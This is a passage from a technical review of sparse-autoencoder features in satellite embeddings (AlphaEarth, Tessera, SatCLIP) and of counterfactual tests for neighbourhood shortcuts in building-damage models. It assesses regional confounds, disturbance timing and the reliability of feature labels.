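Both would get the label "forest". Feature A misses most of the forest, and more than half of the pixels on which feature B is active are something else. Before an analyst says that a classifier relies on forest, they need to know what share of the forest the feature detects and what share of its active pixels are forest, preferably in the region where the classifier will be used. For most of the 20 groups, the best SAE features were also weaker detectors than the best raw dimensions. The most specific SAE feature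 for each group separated it with an average score of 0.75, compared with 0.84 for the corresponding raw dimension, although those raw dimensions aligned with a median of 8 groups.

A feature's label can be no more accurate than the map it comes from. Benson and colleagues note that their maps contain errors, partly contradict each other and describe different years. One land-cover map, for example, describes 2021, while the embeddings describe 2024. Young and Keshav add that a map made from similar satellite data may share errors with the embedding, which would make the label look more accurate than it is. To rely less on static land-cover classes, they tested many of their features against dated events such as fires.

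A feature's label may also not carry over to another training run. Young and Keshav trained five SAEs on the same embeddings from different random starting points. When they matched each feature to its nearest counterpart in another run, the median cosine similarity was 0.63. The average direction of a group of fire-related features was much more stable, at 0.93 to 0.96. This suggests labeling groups of related features, since a single feature may have no close equivalent after retraining.

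### Vegetation type or region?

The most active features in the AlphaEarth SAE were regional. Benson and colleagues ranked the 1,024 Matryoshka features by their share of the code's energy, meaning the sum of all squared activations, and the top six had 40%. For five of the first six principal components of the embeddings, the closest atom in the whole dictionary belonged to one of these six features, with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to 0.79. The closest of 1,024 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.41.

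Benson and colleagues suggest that the training objective explains this. An SAE minimises reconstruction error, so it favours the directions in which embeddings vary most. In AlphaEarth, 91% of the variance lies between patches rather than within them, so the leading components separate regions of the world. SAE activations are usually positive, so features tend to split each component into regional pieces, with one feature covering, for example, the northern end of a north–south contrast.

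Benson and colleagues examined three features that were active mainly on woody vegetation. For each one, they took the 2,000 test patches with the highest activation and looked them up in independent maps of climate and natural vegetation.

- 80% of the patches for one feature had a tropical rainforest climate, and 98% lay in the tropical moist broadleaf forest biome.
- Another was most active in dry savanna and shrubland, with 39% of its patches in hot semi-arid climates.
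- 91% of the patches for the last had a subarctic or cool continental climate, mostly in northern and mountain conifer forest.

Calling these features "rainforest", "dry savanna" and "boreal forest" would imply that the SAE had discovered types of woody vegetation without labels, but Benson and colleagues tested a version of that claim and did not find support for it. They divided all forest patches among up to six features that aligned with forest, and checked how well the resulting groups matched the maps. The groups did not match significantly better than 50 random divisions of the forest into compact areas of the same size (p = 0.14 for natural vegetation and 0.31 for biomes). Climate and vegetation change gradually, so almost any compact piece of forest will lie mostly within one type.

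The random dictionary also produced such features, and its best ones had 98% to 99% of their top patches in the matching climate zones, compared with 93% to 96% for the best trained ones. On the maps, the random savanna feature was confined to the Sahel and missed the savannas of southern Africa, South America and Australia, while the trained feature covered much more of the zone. Random features were also highly active on almost every pixel of their top patches, so they mostly marked the patch's location, whereas the trained features varied within a patch. These are visual comparisons of a few features, and Benson and colleagues say that quantifying the difference would require a measure of coverage.

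Betti and colleagues found a similar mixture when they trained SAEs on models that turn coordinates into embeddings. Some features were active on unrelated things within one region, such as one that responded to both farmland and desert in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa.

A regional feature with a vegetation label can make a shortcut look legitimate to a team checking a classifier. Suppose a deforestation model relies heavily on a feature labelled "rainforest". If the feature mainly marks low-lying tropical land, the model may have learned where its forest labels came from instead of how to recognise forest. Checking where the feature is active on non-forest land in the same region, and on forest elsewhere, would help to determine whether it tracks forest or region. Benson and colleagues conclude that only field data could show whether their three features separate vegetation types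 or mainly regions.

### Sparse features and the area of applicability

SAE features might also help show where a map is unreliable. The standard area of applicability excludes pixels whose inputs are too far from the training data, but distances between embeddings can be misleading if one dimension mixes concepts. For example, if a dimension takes similar values for deciduous forest in the training region and irrigated cropland elsewhere, the cropland may look close to the training forest. If the two activated different SAE features, the distance between their sparse codes would reflect the difference.

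Benson and colleagues tested this idea by predicting canopy height and elevation from embeddings. Each test held out the 1,000 sites nearest to a chosen centre and trained a linear model on the 12,000 nearest sites beyond a gap. The gap was either a distance of 0 to 4,000 kilometres or a difference in climate, which gave 88 hold-outs for each target. For each held-out pixel, they measured the average distance to its five nearest training pixels, weighting each input by its importance in a linear model. They calculated this distance with the raw embedding and again with the SAE's code, then checked how well each version ranked the pixels by size of prediction error.

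| Target | Embedding | Hold-outs where the SAE distance ranked errors better | Median gain in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy height | AlphaEarth | 77 of 88 | +0.17 |
| Canopy height | Tessera | 75 of 88 | +0.21 |
| Elevation | AlphaEarth | 41 of 88 | 0.00 |
| Elevation | Tessera | 49 of 88 | +0.02 |

The gain for canopy height doesn't depend on features that a person could name. Benson and colleagues repeated the test with an untrained code that projects each pixel onto 1,024 random directions and keeps the 16 largest positive values. On AlphaEarth, this random code beat the raw distance in 75 of 88 hold-outs, with a median gain of +0.19, slightly more than the SAE's. On Tessera, it gained about a third as much as the SAE, so the learned dictionary did contribute there.

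They suggest that sparsity helps because canopy height depends on the type of vegetation. A pixel with unfamiliar vegetation activates entries of the code that were inactive throughout the training region, which makes its distance large. Elevation varies continuously within every type of land, so no small set of entries marks an unfamiliar elevation. They have not tested this explanation or the original idea that mixed dimensions cause the raw distance to fail.

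The elevation result also depended on how they scored the test. In an earlier set of hold-outs, they had compared each distance with the errors of a model trained on the same inputs, and the SAE appeared to help with elevation in 70 of 104 cases. Most of that gain came from the SAE-based model being worse at predicting elevation, because larger errors are easier to rank. The gain disappeared when both distances were used to rank the errors of the same model.

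The hold-outs all come from one worldwide sample with known answers, and those that share a centre also share test sites, so the 88 results are not independent. Neither this method nor the standard one can detect concept shift. A better ranking also doesn't show where to draw the boundary of the area. When Benson and colleagues held out Europe for canopy height, the usual threshold excluded 7.5% of the pixels with the raw embedding and 11.2% with the SAE code. The SAE code excluded 526 pixels that the raw embedding kept, but kept 271 that the raw embedding excluded.

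They therefore call the method a research idea rather than a finished tool, and recommend using it alongside the raw distance. The two disagree on 11.5% of pixels in Europe, and those pixels would be a sensible place to collect field data first.

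## Have extracted features exposed artefacts, seasonal cues or regional confounds?

One study traced extracted features to flawed satellite images from around Greenland. Tests for season and region mostly found features that followed real changes on the ground, such as a fire or a change of crop, rather than the date or place. None of the studies showed that any of these features had revealed a cue that harmed a map and that accuracy scores had missed.

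### Image artefacts around Greenland

Betti and colleagues studied location encoders, which take only a latitude and longitude and return an embedding. The embedding can therefore contain only what the model learned about that place in training. The encoders included SatCLIP, which learned by matching coordinates to Sentinel-2 images, GeoCLIP, which learned from Flickr photographs, and Climplicit, which learned from climate data.

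The researchers trained SAEs on the embeddings of 100,000 random places on land and, separately, on those of 100,000 places that people had photographed. With about 20 active features per place, the SAEs explained more than 90% of the variance in the SatCLIP and Climplicit embeddings, but only half to two thirds of the variance in the GeoCLIP embeddings.

The researchers then gave each feature two scores. Visual coherence measures whether pairs of places on which a feature is strongly active also have similar images, as measured by a separate vision model. Geographic coherence measures whether those pairs are close together on the globe. Both scores depend on which places are tested. SatCLIP's most geographically coherent feature scored 0.31 with random places and 0.87 with photographed ones.

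Some of the ten features with the highest visual scores were most active around Greenland, where the Sentinel-2 images contained visible artefacts. A feature can therefore have a high visual score because its images share a defect rather than a landscape. The images come from SatCLIP's training set, so a developer could use such features to find images to remove before retraining.

The features may still represent the place and not the defect. A location encoder receives only coordinates, so a feature that marks the Greenland area would also get a high visual score if the images from there are flawed in the same way. As Young and Keshav point out, anything recovered from a location encoder describes where a place is, not what happened there. Comparing the feature's activation at Greenland sites with clean images and at those with flawed images would help settle this. Betti and colleagues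 don't report that comparison, the number of flawed images or any effect on predictions.

Several features each mixed unrelated things from one region. One responded to both farmland and desert in the Middle East, so a classifier that used it to find farmland could also mark nearby desert. Another responded to both wedding canopies and dance scenes from the same region. Others were more uniform, such as one for rainforest in the Amazon basin and one for Australian desert.

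The researchers also tried describing embeddings with a vocabulary of about 200 geographic terms. GeoCLIP's embeddings of the Sahara matched "desert" and "wadi", while SatCLIP's matched "orchard" and "butte". Anyone who took SatCLIP's terms literally would look for the wrong cue.

### Season and timing

Tessera and AlphaEarth embeddings are annual, so researchers can test their features against dated events. Young and Keshav did this with 3,940 cases from six continents, including fires, logging, storm damage, landslides, new reservoirs and crop fields. Some cases were single events, and others grouped all the pixels that had the same kind of disturbance in the same year within one map tile about 11 kilometres wide.

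They trained SAEs without labels, then searched each dictionary for features that respond to a given type of event. For fire, they took a feature's average activation on burned pixels and subtracted its average on unburned pixels in the same tile. They calculated this contrast for each year and kept a feature if it met three conditions:

1. The contrast is above a threshold in the year when the event should show.
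2. In every earlier year, the contrast is below half the threshold in either direction.
3. From the third year after the event, the contrast is below half its value in the expected year.

The table applies the rule to three invented features, with a threshold of 0.20.

| Feature responds to | Year before fire | Year after fire | Third year after | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freshly burned ground | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Yes |
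| Dry hillsides, where the fire happened to burn | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | No |
| Bare ground that lasts for years | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.35 | No |

In the area of the 2021 Dixie Fire in California, 32 of 1,024 Tessera features passed. Their average activation separated burned from unburned pixels well, and 96% of the pixels with above-median activation had burned. These features also peaked in the first year after three other fires in the region.

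To test the method more widely, Young and Keshav chose features using a subset of the cases in each setting, typically those from the earliest year, and checked whether the group's contrast peaked in the expected year or years for the rest. Because some of the many features will peak at the right time by chance, they also scored 200 random groups of the same size from the same dictionary on the same events. The chosen features dated 85% of the held-out disturbances correctly.

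| Setting | Held-out cases | Chosen features | Median random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landslides, Italy and China | 71 | 100% | 37% |
| Forest loss, East Asia | 317 | 98% | 46% |
| Fire, boreal Canada | 309 | 94% | 20% |
| Fire, western US | 207 | 89% | 14% |
| Logging, Europe | 826 | 83% | 30% |
| Fire, Europe | 151 | 67% | 31% |
| Fire, south-eastern Australia | 274 | 62% | 37% |

The evidence is weakest for Australia, where 95% of the random groups scored between 20% and 64%, a range that includes the chosen features' 62%. The success rate stayed above the random median at every threshold the researchers tried, over a 16-fold range.

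The design rules out two kinds of misleading cue. A feature that marks a region or a hillside has the same contrast before and after the event, so it fails the second condition. A tile-wide change, such as a drought or the loss of a satellite, affects disturbed and undisturbed pixels alike and mostly cancels out.

A cue that appears at the same time as the disturbance could still pass the rule. For example, a landslide exposes bright soil, which cloud-detection software can mistake for cloud. A feature that responded to the resulting drop in valid images could pass as a landslide feature. Most of the settings used the first version of Tessera, whose embeddings changed with the number of observations, and Young and Keshav did not test for this effect. The rule also rejects any feature that marks a fixed place, and someone looking for shortcuts would most want to examine those features.

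### Three storms and the growing season

Young and Keshav ran a sharper test of timing on three windstorms that damaged similar conifer forests in central Europe and the Alps within a year of each other, but on different sides of the new year or the growing season. They predicted that the damage would be clearest in the year containing the first growing season after each storm. They selected the features using 12 tiles damaged by Storm Friederike and tested them on other tiles.

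| Storm | Date | Predicted peak | Tiles that peaked then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier | 10 November 2017 | 2018 | 6 of 6 |
| Friederike | 18 January 2018 | 2018 | 23 of 23 |
| Vaia | Late October 2018 | 2019 | 41 of 60 |

If the features had followed the storm's calendar year, Xavier would have peaked in 2017 and Vaia in 2018. The result for Vaia is less clear than the others because about a third of its tiles did not peak in the predicted year.

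Fires showed the same dependence on regrowth. Only 2% of wildfires in the western United States peaked in the year they burned, compared with 80% of controlled burns in the south-east. Western conifer forests don't regrow before the season ends, but south-eastern undergrowth recovers within weeks, so its first regrowth falls in the year of the burn.

Ignoring this timing can create a shortcut. Suppose a team labels forest that Vaia damaged and pairs the labels with embeddings for 2018. Most of the measurements behind those embeddings come from before the storm, when the trees were still standing. A classifier would have little evidence of damage to learn from, and might instead learn to label forest in the Alps as damaged.

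The two products also differ in how long a fire shows in their embeddings. Young and Keshav selected fire features separately for Tessera and AlphaEarth and compared them on the same 240 large fires in the western United States. Tessera's features peaked in the first growing season after 216 of the fires, but AlphaEarth's did so after only 84. For most of the other fires, AlphaEarth's features peaked over the next two to four years. A model that maps this year's fires from AlphaEarth embeddings might therefore also include older ones.

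It is less clear whether embeddings record when in the year an event happened. Young and Keshav compared AlphaEarth features with radar alerts that dated 17,014 forest clearings in the Amazon to the day, and found no timing finer than a year. Knezevic, Atzberger and colleagues (2026) did find finer timing in *Annual Earth-observation embeddings encode wildfire disturbance and support simplified burned area mapping*. They trained a random forest to predict the day a fire started from the embeddings of its burned pixels. The average error for US fires was 22 days with Tessera and 37 with AlphaEarth. For fires that Tessera also mapped well, it was 13 days.

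Fire seasons vary by region, so the random forest may have inferred part of the date from the location. Either way, the date could be recovered from the embedding, and a classifier could use it too. Failing to find a date among the extracted features doesn't rule this out.

### Region

To check whether a feature responds to a crop or to the place where the crop grows, Young and Keshav varied the crop while keeping the place constant, then varied the place while keeping the crop constant.

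Farmers in the US Corn Belt often alternate corn and soy in the same field. The soil, climate, slope and coordinates stay the same, so a feature that marks any of these would stay active when the crop changes. The researchers chose the feature that best matched corn on one Iowa tile in 2020. Corn made up 91% of the pixels where the feature was active, compared with 45% of the whole tile.

| Pixels on the Iowa tile | Feature | Active in 2020 | Active in 2021 |
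|---|---|---|---|
| Changed from corn to soy | Corn | 82% | 5% |
| Changed from corn to soy | Soy | 5% | 83% |

On pixels that stayed in corn, both shares were nearly constant, even though the weather and the available images also changed between the two years. If either change had switched the corn feature off, it would probably have done so in these fields too.

The same corn feature was also the best single match for corn on 99 of 100 Corn Belt tiles. When the researchers labelled each pixel by its strongest crop feature, the label changed on 95.6% of the pixels where the crop rotated between corn and soy.

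In the second test, Young and Keshav trained a dictionary on one region, chose features for a crop there, and used them unchanged to identify the same crop in a region excluded from training. They measured success with the AUC, the probability that a random pixel of the crop ranks above a random pixel from its surroundings (0.5 for guessing).

| Target | Chosen in | Tested in | AUC at home | AUC in the new region |
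|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | Arkansas | Sacramento Valley, California | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Winter wheat | Southern US Plains | France, Germany, Poland and Hungary | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fire | California | Europe | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The wheat features worked as well in Europe as in America, even though the raw embeddings differ greatly between the two continents. In the raw embeddings, European wheat was closer to other European cropland (a scaled distance of 0.69) than to American wheat (0.97), so a method that classified pixels by their nearest neighbours could mistake European wheat for another European crop.

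However, the researchers picked crops with similar growing methods and calendars in both regions, so this test did not separate the crop from its season. Winter wheat is green early in the year on both continents, so features that responded to any early-greening crop might transfer equally well. The similar calendars may also explain why the result differs so much from the failed transfer of AlphaEarth crop classifiers between the United States and India, where the growing season didn't match the embedding's calendar year.

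The fire features lost accuracy in Europe, which suggests that they partly reflect Californian forest or the severity of Californian fires. On the pixels where they were active, location explained 55% to 58% of the variance in the raw embeddings, compared with 26% for rice and 39% for wheat. The fire features still responded more to fire than to other damage. Their response to European fires was typically at the 87th percentile of random feature groups, compared with the 45th for logging and the 42nd for wind damage.

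### Same surface, different cause

Logging, wind and bark beetles all remove a forest's canopy abruptly, and Young and Keshav found that the features for these disturbances largely overlap. They then took 309 matched pairs, each with one case of logging and one of wind or beetle damage, and ranked the cases using only the features that belonged to just one of the two groups. About half of the cases in every tenth of the ranking were logging, so even these features didn't separate logging from wind or beetle damage.

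Causes are easier to distinguish when they leave different surfaces. Controlled burns in the south-eastern United States, for example, are usually milder than wildfires. When the researchers ranked fires of similar size by how strongly they activated wildfire features, wildfires made up 88% to 94% of each of the top four deciles, compared with 57% of all the fires.

If a classifier uses these embeddings to separate storm damage from logging and gets a high test score, it may be using the region, the slope or the distance from a road, since the surface itself seems to provide little evidence of the cause. That would be a reason to test it in a region where storms and logging occur on the same kind of land. The feature analysis can't prove that the embeddings lack information about the cause, because the SAE leaves some of their variance unexplained.

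An ablation experiment tested whether the fire features were how the embedding represented fire or only correlated with it. In an ablation, a researcher removes one component and measures what changes. Young and Keshav proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a linear probe to separate burned from unburned pixels on the Dixie Fire tile, using blocks of land on a checkerboard pattern to keep training and test pixels apart.
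2. For each pixel, they multiplied each of the 32 fire features' directions by its activation and subtracted the total from the embedding. In symbols, x′ = x − Σ fⱼ dⱼ, where fⱼ is the activation of feature j and dⱼ its direction.
3. They ran the same probe, without retraining, on the altered embeddings.
4. They repeated this with 200 random groups of 32 features.

Removing the fire features reduced the fire probe's accuracy by 19 percentage points, while removing random groups of features had almost no effect. Probes for slope direction and for trees versus grass lost no more accuracy without the fire features than without random groups. The fire features therefore account for much of what the fire probe used to detect fire.

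The researchers chose the features and measured their effect on the same tile. The random groups contained as many features as the fire group, but removing them may have changed the embedding by a different amount, which could explain part of the difference. This is less likely because the slope and tree probes were unaffected. A retrained probe might also find other evidence of fire in what remains of the embedding.

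### Studies of individual dimensions

Van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026), in *NeurEO*, studied AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions directly, without an SAE, by borrowing a technique neuroscientists use to find out what makes a neuron fire. They took embeddings for 100 sites in the United Kingdom, each 1.28 kilometres wide, with maps of elevation and nine land-cover classes. For each dimension, they cut a window of 21 by 21 pixels around each pixel of a map, weighted the window by the dimension's value at the centre, and averaged the windows. The average shows which surroundings go with high values and in which direction they lie.

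Dimension 47 was high over water and on the northern edges of woodland, and low on the southern edges. The researchers don't explain why, but trees in Britain shade the ground to their north, so the dimension may partly follow sunlight. Young and Keshav found a Tessera feature that also varied with direction, with 91% of its active pixels on south-facing slopes, compared with 55% of the tile. Either could become a shortcut if the sites in one class happened to face the same way.

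Van der Plas and colleagues also found that a linear model with all ten maps explained 46% of the variance in the embeddings on average. A method that looks for the best-matching combinations of dimensions raised this to 60%. The unexplained variance could reflect crops, soil, season or image artefacts, which the analysis can't separate. The sites come from a dataset of butterfly habitats in one country, and the researchers present the work as a proof of concept.

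Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?*, looked for dimensions that specialise in one land-cover class. In each of more than 130,000 experiments, they chose a rectangle of land containing a given class, trained a model to separate that class from the rest, and ranked the dimensions by importance. They then retrained the model, adding dimensions one at a time from the top of the ranking. Reaching 98% of the full performance took two dimensions for water, six for tree cover and twelve for shrubland. A dimension counted as a specialist if only one class needed it.

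These labels are weaker evidence than they seem. Dimension 64 is labelled the specialist for water, but it ranked among the two most important dimensions in only 14% of the water experiments, compared with about 3% if the ranking were random. The models in most of these experiments therefore relied mainly on other dimensions. The experiments also split the pixels of each rectangle at random, so high scores don't show that the chosen dimensions would work elsewhere.

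Benavides-Martínez and colleagues interpreted the dimensions after seeing which classes needed them. When several classes shared a dimension, they looked first for a common physical property and, if they couldn't find one, for evidence that the classes occur near each other. Dimension 15 helped identify both the snow class and the moss or lichen class, so they described it as marking bright surfaces at high latitudes. In a mountain landscape, both classes may lie above the trees, so a dimension that followed elevation could get the same description, and a team that trusted the description would miss the elevation shortcut.

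A dimension's meaning may also vary from place to place. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* fitted linear probes for several environmental properties across the United States, and again at 500 places using 100 neighbouring points for each. The cosine similarity between the local and national probe directions was 0.14 for rainfall, 0.21 for temperature and 0.36 for elevation, compared with about 0.10 for two random directions.

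The study concludes that no single dictionary of dimensions can describe local variation everywhere. Part of the disagreement could be noise, since each local probe estimated 64 weights from 100 points. But a team that identifies an "elevation direction" from national data should check it locally before using it to rule out a shortcut in one valley.

### From a feature to a flawed map

To show that feature analysis catches harmful shortcuts, a study must find a suspicious feature, show that an accurate model relies on it, and confirm that the resulting map is wrong because of it. None of these studies did all three. Most used features to learn what an embedding contains, not to audit a finished map. Benson and colleagues tried two practical uses but consider neither reliable enough yet.

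Two studies found problems in maps made from embeddings, but neither used extracted features to find them. El Moussaoui and colleagues mapped farmland in Morocco from three kinds of input, with an overall accuracy of 0.85 to 0.86 for each. But tree cover ranged from 14.57% of the mapped area with surface reflectance to 29.79% with AlphaEarth embeddings. The accuracy scores don't show which map is closer to the truth, and the study's correlations between individual embedding dimensions and vegetation measurements don't explain the extra tree cover.

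Knezevic and colleagues trained a network on Tessera embeddings to map burned land, using image tiles from other US states, and applied it to all of California for 2021. The map captured 97% of the officially recorded burned area. It also contained 2,713 patches that touched no recorded fire, which made up 4.7% of the mapped burned area.

The researchers checked the 50 largest of these patches by eye against satellite images. Twenty-two were real fires missing from the records, and 28 were false alarms. The false alarms clustered in the snowy southern Sierra Nevada and the hills around Los Angeles, with others on farmland. Every training tile was centred on a fire, so the network had trained on few landscapes without one. It may have learned a cue that snow or dry hills share with burned land, or it may have made errors because these landscapes were unlike its training data.

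In a separate test on fires across the United States, a random forest trained on Tessera embeddings missed much more of the burned area when a fire started in November or December. The embedding for that year draws on few images taken after such a fire.

Checking whether the 32 fire features from the Dixie Fire are active on the snowy patches could help to explain the false alarms in California. If they were, the embedding itself would represent snow and burned ground similarly, and if not, the network must have relied on something else. Both studies used the first version of Tessera, so researchers could run this test on existing embeddings, but neither study reports it.

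## How can one show that a model actually uses a cue?

A probe can show that an embedding contains a cue, such as the location of a solar farm, but a map made from that embedding may not depend on the cue. To find out whether a model uses a cue, researchers run a counterfactual test, in which they change the cue, keep everything else the same and record whether the prediction changes. Few studies of Earth observation models include such a test, and the most detailed of them concerns building damage.

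### Present or used

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of a network that encodes information its output does not use. The network receives three numbers and has three hidden units. The first adds the first two numbers, the second adds all three, and the third copies the last one. The output uses only the second unit. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit would recover the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, but replacing the 5 with 100 would leave the output at 9.

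The same can happen in large networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that an accurate probe doesn't prove that the model uses the property. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property, or later layers may never use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on the language model BERT by removing properties from its representation and measuring the effect on its predictions. How well a probe could detect a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the task.

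The solar-farm experiment therefore shows only that a crop classifier could use location. Young and Keshav went further by removing fire features from Tessera embeddings, which lowered the accuracy of a fire probe. But they had trained that probe themselves, so the result doesn't show what any finished fire map relies on.

Removing information from inside a model can also go wrong. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two problems that earlier studies found. Some of the information may survive the removal, or the removal may damage other properties that correlate with the target. Removing location information would probably cause the second problem. If a team deleted every direction in an embedding that predicts latitude, it would also delete much of the information about temperature and growing season, so a drop in crop accuracy would be weak evidence that the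 model had used latitude itself.

### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers who edit a model's input can check what changed. Suppose a team suspects that the plantation model uses slope. The team should take one plantation and replace its slope value while leaving the canopy data alone, then replace the canopy data while keeping the original slope. Comparing the model's predictions on flat and steep land isn't enough, because flat land also has different soils and more roads.

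| | Slope changed, canopy kept | Canopy changed, slope kept |
|---|---|---|
| Model that uses slope | Prediction flips | Prediction stays |
| Model that uses canopy | Prediction stays | Prediction flips |

Researchers usually measure the effect of changing a cue as the share of predictions that flip or the average change in predicted probability. Changing the cue is easy when it is a separate input, such as slope. If it is part of an image, such as the street around a house, researchers have to edit the image.

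### Buildings that differ from their neighbours

*Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, by Guo, Wan and colleagues, examines whether damage models infer a building's damage from its neighbourhood. The team used xBD, a public collection of satellite images from before and after 19 disasters. Each labelled building has one of four damage levels, from no damage to destroyed. The researchers tested nine models of several designs, including the winner of xView2, the contest built on this dataset. Two of the models also receive each building's outline as input.

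First they sorted the 53,850 test buildings by how well they matched their neighbours, meaning other buildings within 64 pixels, or about 30 metres.

| Group | Definition | Buildings | Result for the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant | At least 75% of neighbours have the same damage level | 43,056 | 94–96% given the right level |
| Isolated damaged | Damaged, but fewer than 25% of neighbours are | 704 | 50–68% detected as damaged |
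| Isolated intact | Intact, but at least 75% of neighbours are damaged | 544 | 57–78% classified as intact |
| Different level | Damaged, with at least 25% of neighbours damaged but fewer than 25% at the same level | 694 | 38–47% given the right level |

The other 8,852 buildings had mixed neighbours or none. The last three groups in the table make up only 3.6% of the test set, so getting them all wrong would lower a model's overall accuracy by at most 3.6 points. The usual benchmark score hides the problem for the same reason. The nine models had macro-F1 scores between 0.786 and 0.822, and the contest winner, which scored highest, came fifth on isolated buildings.

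This shows where the models fail but not why. A single damaged house may simply be harder to recognise than one in a destroyed block.

### Moving a building to another street

To find the cause, Guo and colleagues moved buildings into different surroundings without changing the buildings' own pixels:

1. They drew 500 damaged buildings with damaged neighbours, and 500 intact buildings with intact neighbours.
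2. They cut out each building with a rim of 4 pixels, from both the "before" and the "after" image.
3. They pasted it onto open ground in another image, at least 2 pixels from any building and without covering one.
4. They chose sites with at least four neighbours. For the damaged buildings, all the neighbours were intact. For the intact buildings, all had major damage or were destroyed.
5. They ran the models on the edited images and counted a building as damaged if the predicted probability of any damage exceeded 0.5.

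The study reports results for seven of the models, on disasters other than floods. After the move, the models classified only 11–23% of the damaged buildings as damaged, but 73–87% of the intact ones. In another variant, the researchers removed the building and filled the gap with an artificial background, and the models still classified 56–89% of the empty sites as damaged.

The building's pixels were the same before and after the move, so the surroundings must account for most of these changes. Guo and colleagues extend this conclusion to the two models that receive building outlines. They give no relocation results for either, though both made similar errors on real isolated buildings.

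The researchers also trained a classifier that receives only the building and its 4-pixel rim. Moving a building barely affected this classifier, which still classified 90–91% of the moved damaged buildings as damaged and only 4–5% of the moved intact ones. The building's pixels therefore contain enough evidence to classify most of these cases correctly.

But this classifier missed 38–46% of the real isolated buildings that had been destroyed, six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings in destroyed streets. It can't use the street, so a neighbourhood shortcut can't explain these errors. Isolated damage is rare in the training data, and it may also look different from the widespread debris of a destroyed block. The low detection of isolated damage therefore has two causes, and someone who looked only at the accuracy for each group would have attributed all of it to the shortcut.

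### Why floods are different

Guo and colleagues left floods out of the relocation results because xBD's flood labels depend partly on a building's surroundings. A building with water around it counts as having minor damage, and one surrounded by water or mud counts as having major damage. A model that uses the surroundings in a flood is therefore doing the task as defined. If a researcher moved a flooded house onto dry ground, its correct label would change, so a changed prediction would not be an error.

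Results from the classifier that receives only the building confirm that the difference matters. Compared with a similar classifier that also receives the surroundings, its macro-F1 was 0.09 lower on floods but only 0.01 lower on other disasters. A counterfactual test therefore requires the team to know that changing the cue leaves the correct label the same, which no experiment can decide for them.

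### A remedy that adds evidence from the building

Because neighbours are informative on average, Guo and colleagues kept them in the existing models, added two small classifiers and combined the three predictions. One is the classifier that receives only the building. The other also receives the surroundings, but in half of its training examples the researchers replaced these with the surroundings of another building from the same disaster and kept the label, which made the surroundings a less reliable guide during training. They also sampled buildings that differ from their neighbours five times as often.

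The three classifiers are combined by multiplying their probabilities for each damage level and choosing the level with the largest product. This lets one confident classifier outweigh the other two. Suppose the existing model gives a house in an intact street a probability of 0.95 for "intact" and 0.05 for "destroyed", the building-only classifier gives 0.02 and 0.98, and the third gives 0.60 and 0.40. The products are 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.011 for "intact" and 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.020 for "destroyed", so "destroyed" is chosen. Averaging the probabilities would have led to "intact", with 0.52.

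For floods, they use the existing model alone. Without this rule, the additions lowered the flood score of five of the nine models.

| | Existing models | With the two classifiers added |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, all buildings | 0.786–0.822 | 0.796–0.825 |
| Damaged building moved among intact ones, still classified as damaged | 11–23% | 42–54% |
| Intact building moved among damaged ones, classified as damaged | 73–87% | 27–44% |
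| Real isolated damaged buildings detected, average | 61% | 62% |
| Real isolated intact buildings classified as intact, average | 69% | 76% |

In the first three rows, the models rely less on the street without losing overall accuracy, but moving intact buildings to different surroundings still flips the prediction for more than a quarter of them. Combining any three models tends to help a little, so the researchers also combined three ordinary classifiers. That raised macro-F1 just as much but barely improved the results for isolated buildings.

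The last two rows show that on real buildings the remedy helps mostly by reducing false alarms. Detection of isolated damage hardly improved on average and got slightly worse for three models, so on this benchmark the remedy does little for a rescue team looking for the one collapsed house in an intact street.

The additions did more in İslahiye, a Turkish town that the 2023 earthquakes hit and that no model had trained on. There, 43% of damaged buildings have mostly intact surroundings, compared with 10% in xBD for disasters other than floods. The additions raised the share of destroyed buildings classified as destroyed from 1% to 32% for one model, and from about 31% to 42% for the two others tested. On the snowy edge of the town, they cut one model's false alarms from 11 of 38 intact buildings to 2. Snow had changed the ground around these houses between the two images, and the model had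 treated the change as a sign of damage.

### Training on pasted buildings

In earlier work, Melamed, Johnson and colleagues (2022) had found the same weakness and tried a simpler remedy. For *xFBD*, they made test images with exactly one damaged building. They took a "before" image from the 2018 tsunami in Palu, Indonesia, and blended into it one damaged building from the real "after" image. The result served as the new "after" image, and every other building was labelled "undamaged".

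They took the "before" image from another date because, if they had used the same picture for both, the pasted building would have been the only difference and a model could have found it by simple subtraction. With real "after" images, this substitution lowered the fourth-placed contest model's F1 score for destroyed buildings from 0.77 to 0.70.

Scores fell much further on the edited scenes, where the same model's F1 score for destroyed buildings was 0.07, compared with 0.82 on ordinary test images. Part of this drop occurs because a few false alarms sharply lower an F1 score when each image has only one damaged building. But Guo and colleagues also counted detections directly, and their existing models found only 1–6% of the pasted buildings.

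Melamed and colleagues then continued training the fourth-placed model on such composites and tested it on 90 buildings, including 45 real isolated damaged ones. Its F1 score rose from 0 to 0.51 for major damage and from 0 to 0.19 for destroyed buildings, and fell from 0.70 to 0.66 for undamaged ones. They concluded that the composites were realistic enough to stand in for real cases.

Guo and colleagues repeated the idea on a larger scale, and the benefit disappeared:

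| Classifier | Pasted buildings detected | Real isolated damaged buildings detected | Real isolated intact buildings classified as intact | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 58.4% | 75.4% | 0.785 |
| Retrained on composites | 88% | 60.7% | 72.6% | 0.773 |
| Original with the two added classifiers | – | 60.7% | 79.5% | 0.796 |

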